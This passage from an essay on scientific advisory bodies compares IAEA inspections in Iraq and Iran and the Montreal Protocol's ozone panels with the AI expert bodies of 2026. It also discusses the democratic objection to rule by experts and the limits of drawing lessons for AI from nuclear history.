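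The agency did much better in 2003, but its findings did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. In March its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. After the invasion, American investigators reached the same conclusion. The inspectors had good data on a question they could answer by measurement, but the United States, which had the power to start the war, did not wait for them to finish.

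Iran presented both problems. As Wasil and colleagues recount, an exiled opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then found violations. A deal that took effect in 2016 gave inspectors extensive access. The United States withdrew from it in 2018, although the agency was reporting that Iran was complying.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency lost access to the most important ones. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to IAEA (2025), but a new war began in February 2026. In June, IAEA (2026) said the conflict had harmed the whole safeguards system. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November that inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, and that the agency could not conclude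 that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

The agency worries most about the 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran held before the 2025 attacks. This uranium contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, so more than ten of the agency's significant quantities are unaccounted for.

Iran's representative, Najafi (2025), blamed the attacks when he addressed the agency's board in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*. A year later, a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency still has some information about the bombed sites, and its director, Rafael Grossi, said in the autumn of 2026 that nothing suggested Iran had tried to repair them. But an agency that needs its host's permission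 to collect data can lose access when other governments most want an answer.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of expert assessments leading to stricter rules. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs slowly destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In his 1992 essay, Haas named ozone as a case in which experts framed the issue and identified specific policies for governments to adopt.

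The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it also required members to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using assessments by expert panels. One panel studies the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the available technology and its cost. The first assessments showed that the original cuts were too small. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

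The panels met four of the five conditions. They could estimate how much ozone a given cut would save. Scientists could measure the gases in the air without anyone's permission, and in 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, much of which they later traced to eastern China. The treaty's timetable included a place for the panels' findings, and most governments wanted to know whether the limits were strict enough.

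The ozone panels did not meet the condition of independence. The technology panel relied heavily on engineers from companies that made or used ozone-depleting chemicals. This could have been a serious conflict of interest, but the engineers also knew which substitutes worked, and some of their employers hoped to sell those substitutes. The arrangement would have been much riskier if every company had stood to lose from a ban.

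The treaty passes all three tests of success: governments adopted the scientists' advice, they largely complied, and the ozone layer is recovering. A 2022 assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Other factors besides the panels' work contributed to this success: a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

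### The objection to rule by experts

Even an expert body that meets all five conditions may have no right to decide. According to Haas, the physicist Harvey Brooks in 1965 described much of the century's social progress as a transfer of public policy from politics to expertise. Critics see this transfer as a loss of democracy. Voters did not elect the experts and cannot remove them, and technical decisions often also settle who profits and who bears the risk. Haas largely agrees. He writes that scientists lend such decisions a "veneer of objectivity", but that they remain political because they distribute costs and benefits.

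The usual reply is that politicians can choose the aim and leave experts to establish the facts. This division works less well when a technical answer requires choosing between two kinds of mistake, such as missing a secret nuclear test and raising a false alarm. But seismologists can report both error rates and let elected politicians choose the balance between them, which would answer much of the objection.

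Lay people can also make such choices after hearing from experts, as the Cambridge citizens' board on gene splicing did. The board took months, so a similar one for AI may be better suited to reviewing general rules than individual models.

A stronger reply is that politicians without independent experts depend on whoever already has the information, so they don't gain control by going without them. Officials were in this position when they trusted General Groves's forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

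Haas (2018) argues in *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics* that scientists have influence only as long as governments voluntarily trust them. He counts more than 32 international science panels and 140 global environmental assessments since 1977. Governments are clearly willing to commission science, but these counts don't measure whether they act on it. Haas thinks impartiality and openness help preserve trust, though he admits that little research shows which qualities matter to which audiences.

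The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change contained errors about melting glaciers. A 2010 review criticised the panel's slow response, its opaque management and the inconsistent way its working groups described uncertainty. A body can apparently lose trust by handling a mistake badly, even when its main findings hold up.

### The AI bodies of 2026

None of the main expert bodies on AI meets all five conditions.

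| Body | Narrow question? | Own data? | Independent? | Must a decision wait? | Does its political master want the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No | Mostly | No | Most governments do, but not the US |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Mostly | No | Some governments do |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Yes, when testing models | Yes, if companies give access | From companies, not from government | No | Yes |
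| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, when testing models | Yes, if companies give access | From companies, not from government | No | In part |
| METR inside Anthropic | In part | Yes, with limits | Unpaid, but needs Anthropic's permission | No | It has none, but Anthropic invited it |
| EU scientific panel | In part | No, but the AI Office can demand data | Yes, on paper | No, but its alerts can start an inquiry | Probably |

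The biggest weakness of these bodies is that no decision has to wait for them. A company can release a model before the British institute has finished testing it, and governments can ignore the UN panel's reports. The EU panel comes closest to being able to delay a decision, because it can issue formal alerts.

The two government institutes also depend on what they are shown, as inspectors in Iraq did before 1991. They test models that companies choose to submit, and may learn nothing about a more capable model that a company uses only internally. Embedded evaluators partly solve this problem, but METR accepted limits on what it could see and publish in exchange for access, while a body with legal powers could demand more.

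Legislators could borrow the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews without giving experts the final decision. A law could require regulators to reconsider a computing threshold, such as the EU's, every year, and to wait for an expert report on what models trained with that much computing can do before deciding whether to change it. The experts' question would be fairly narrow and the answer measurable. Regulators would still need the companies' data, and the protocol's four-year interval between reviews, though suited to the ozone layer, would be far too long for AI.

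### How much the cases can show

Eight cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. If each of the six conditions in the first table were either present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways, and eight cases could cover at most eight of them. Several explanations will therefore fit the cases equally well.

The cases are also famous. People remember scientists who gave dramatic warnings or lost dramatic arguments, and tend to forget committees that quietly prevented an accident or quietly failed. The cases are not independent either, since AI researchers copied the biologists by meeting at Asilomar. Finally, each outcome had many causes. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the failure of the atomic plan as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They suggest paying more attention to how officials used information and formed their beliefs than to how the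 story ended.

AI is also hard to compare with nuclear technology because the two differ so much. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found three uses of the analogy that do not depend on the technologies being closely similar.

First, it supplies concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted to AI. They argue that a country might hesitate to seek dominance through AI if its rivals could sabotage its systems. The comparison also makes it clearer how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas nobody can see a similar limit to the strategic value of AI.

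Second, the analogy provides warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because secrets would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. A finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a useful warning.

Third, it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 governments seriously considered an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work, so a similar proposal for AI has a precedent. This is the weakest of the three uses, because a precedent for discussing an idea is not evidence that it would work.

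Hatz's conclusion that the nuclear analogy is useful depends partly on how she chose the studies. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so writers who found nothing to learn from it were unlikely to be included. Many of the 43 studies do criticise particular comparisons, especially the idea of an atomic agency for AI. Hatz also found that, as AI has developed, scholars have shifted their attention from the first years of the atomic age to later treaties and inspections. She warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.
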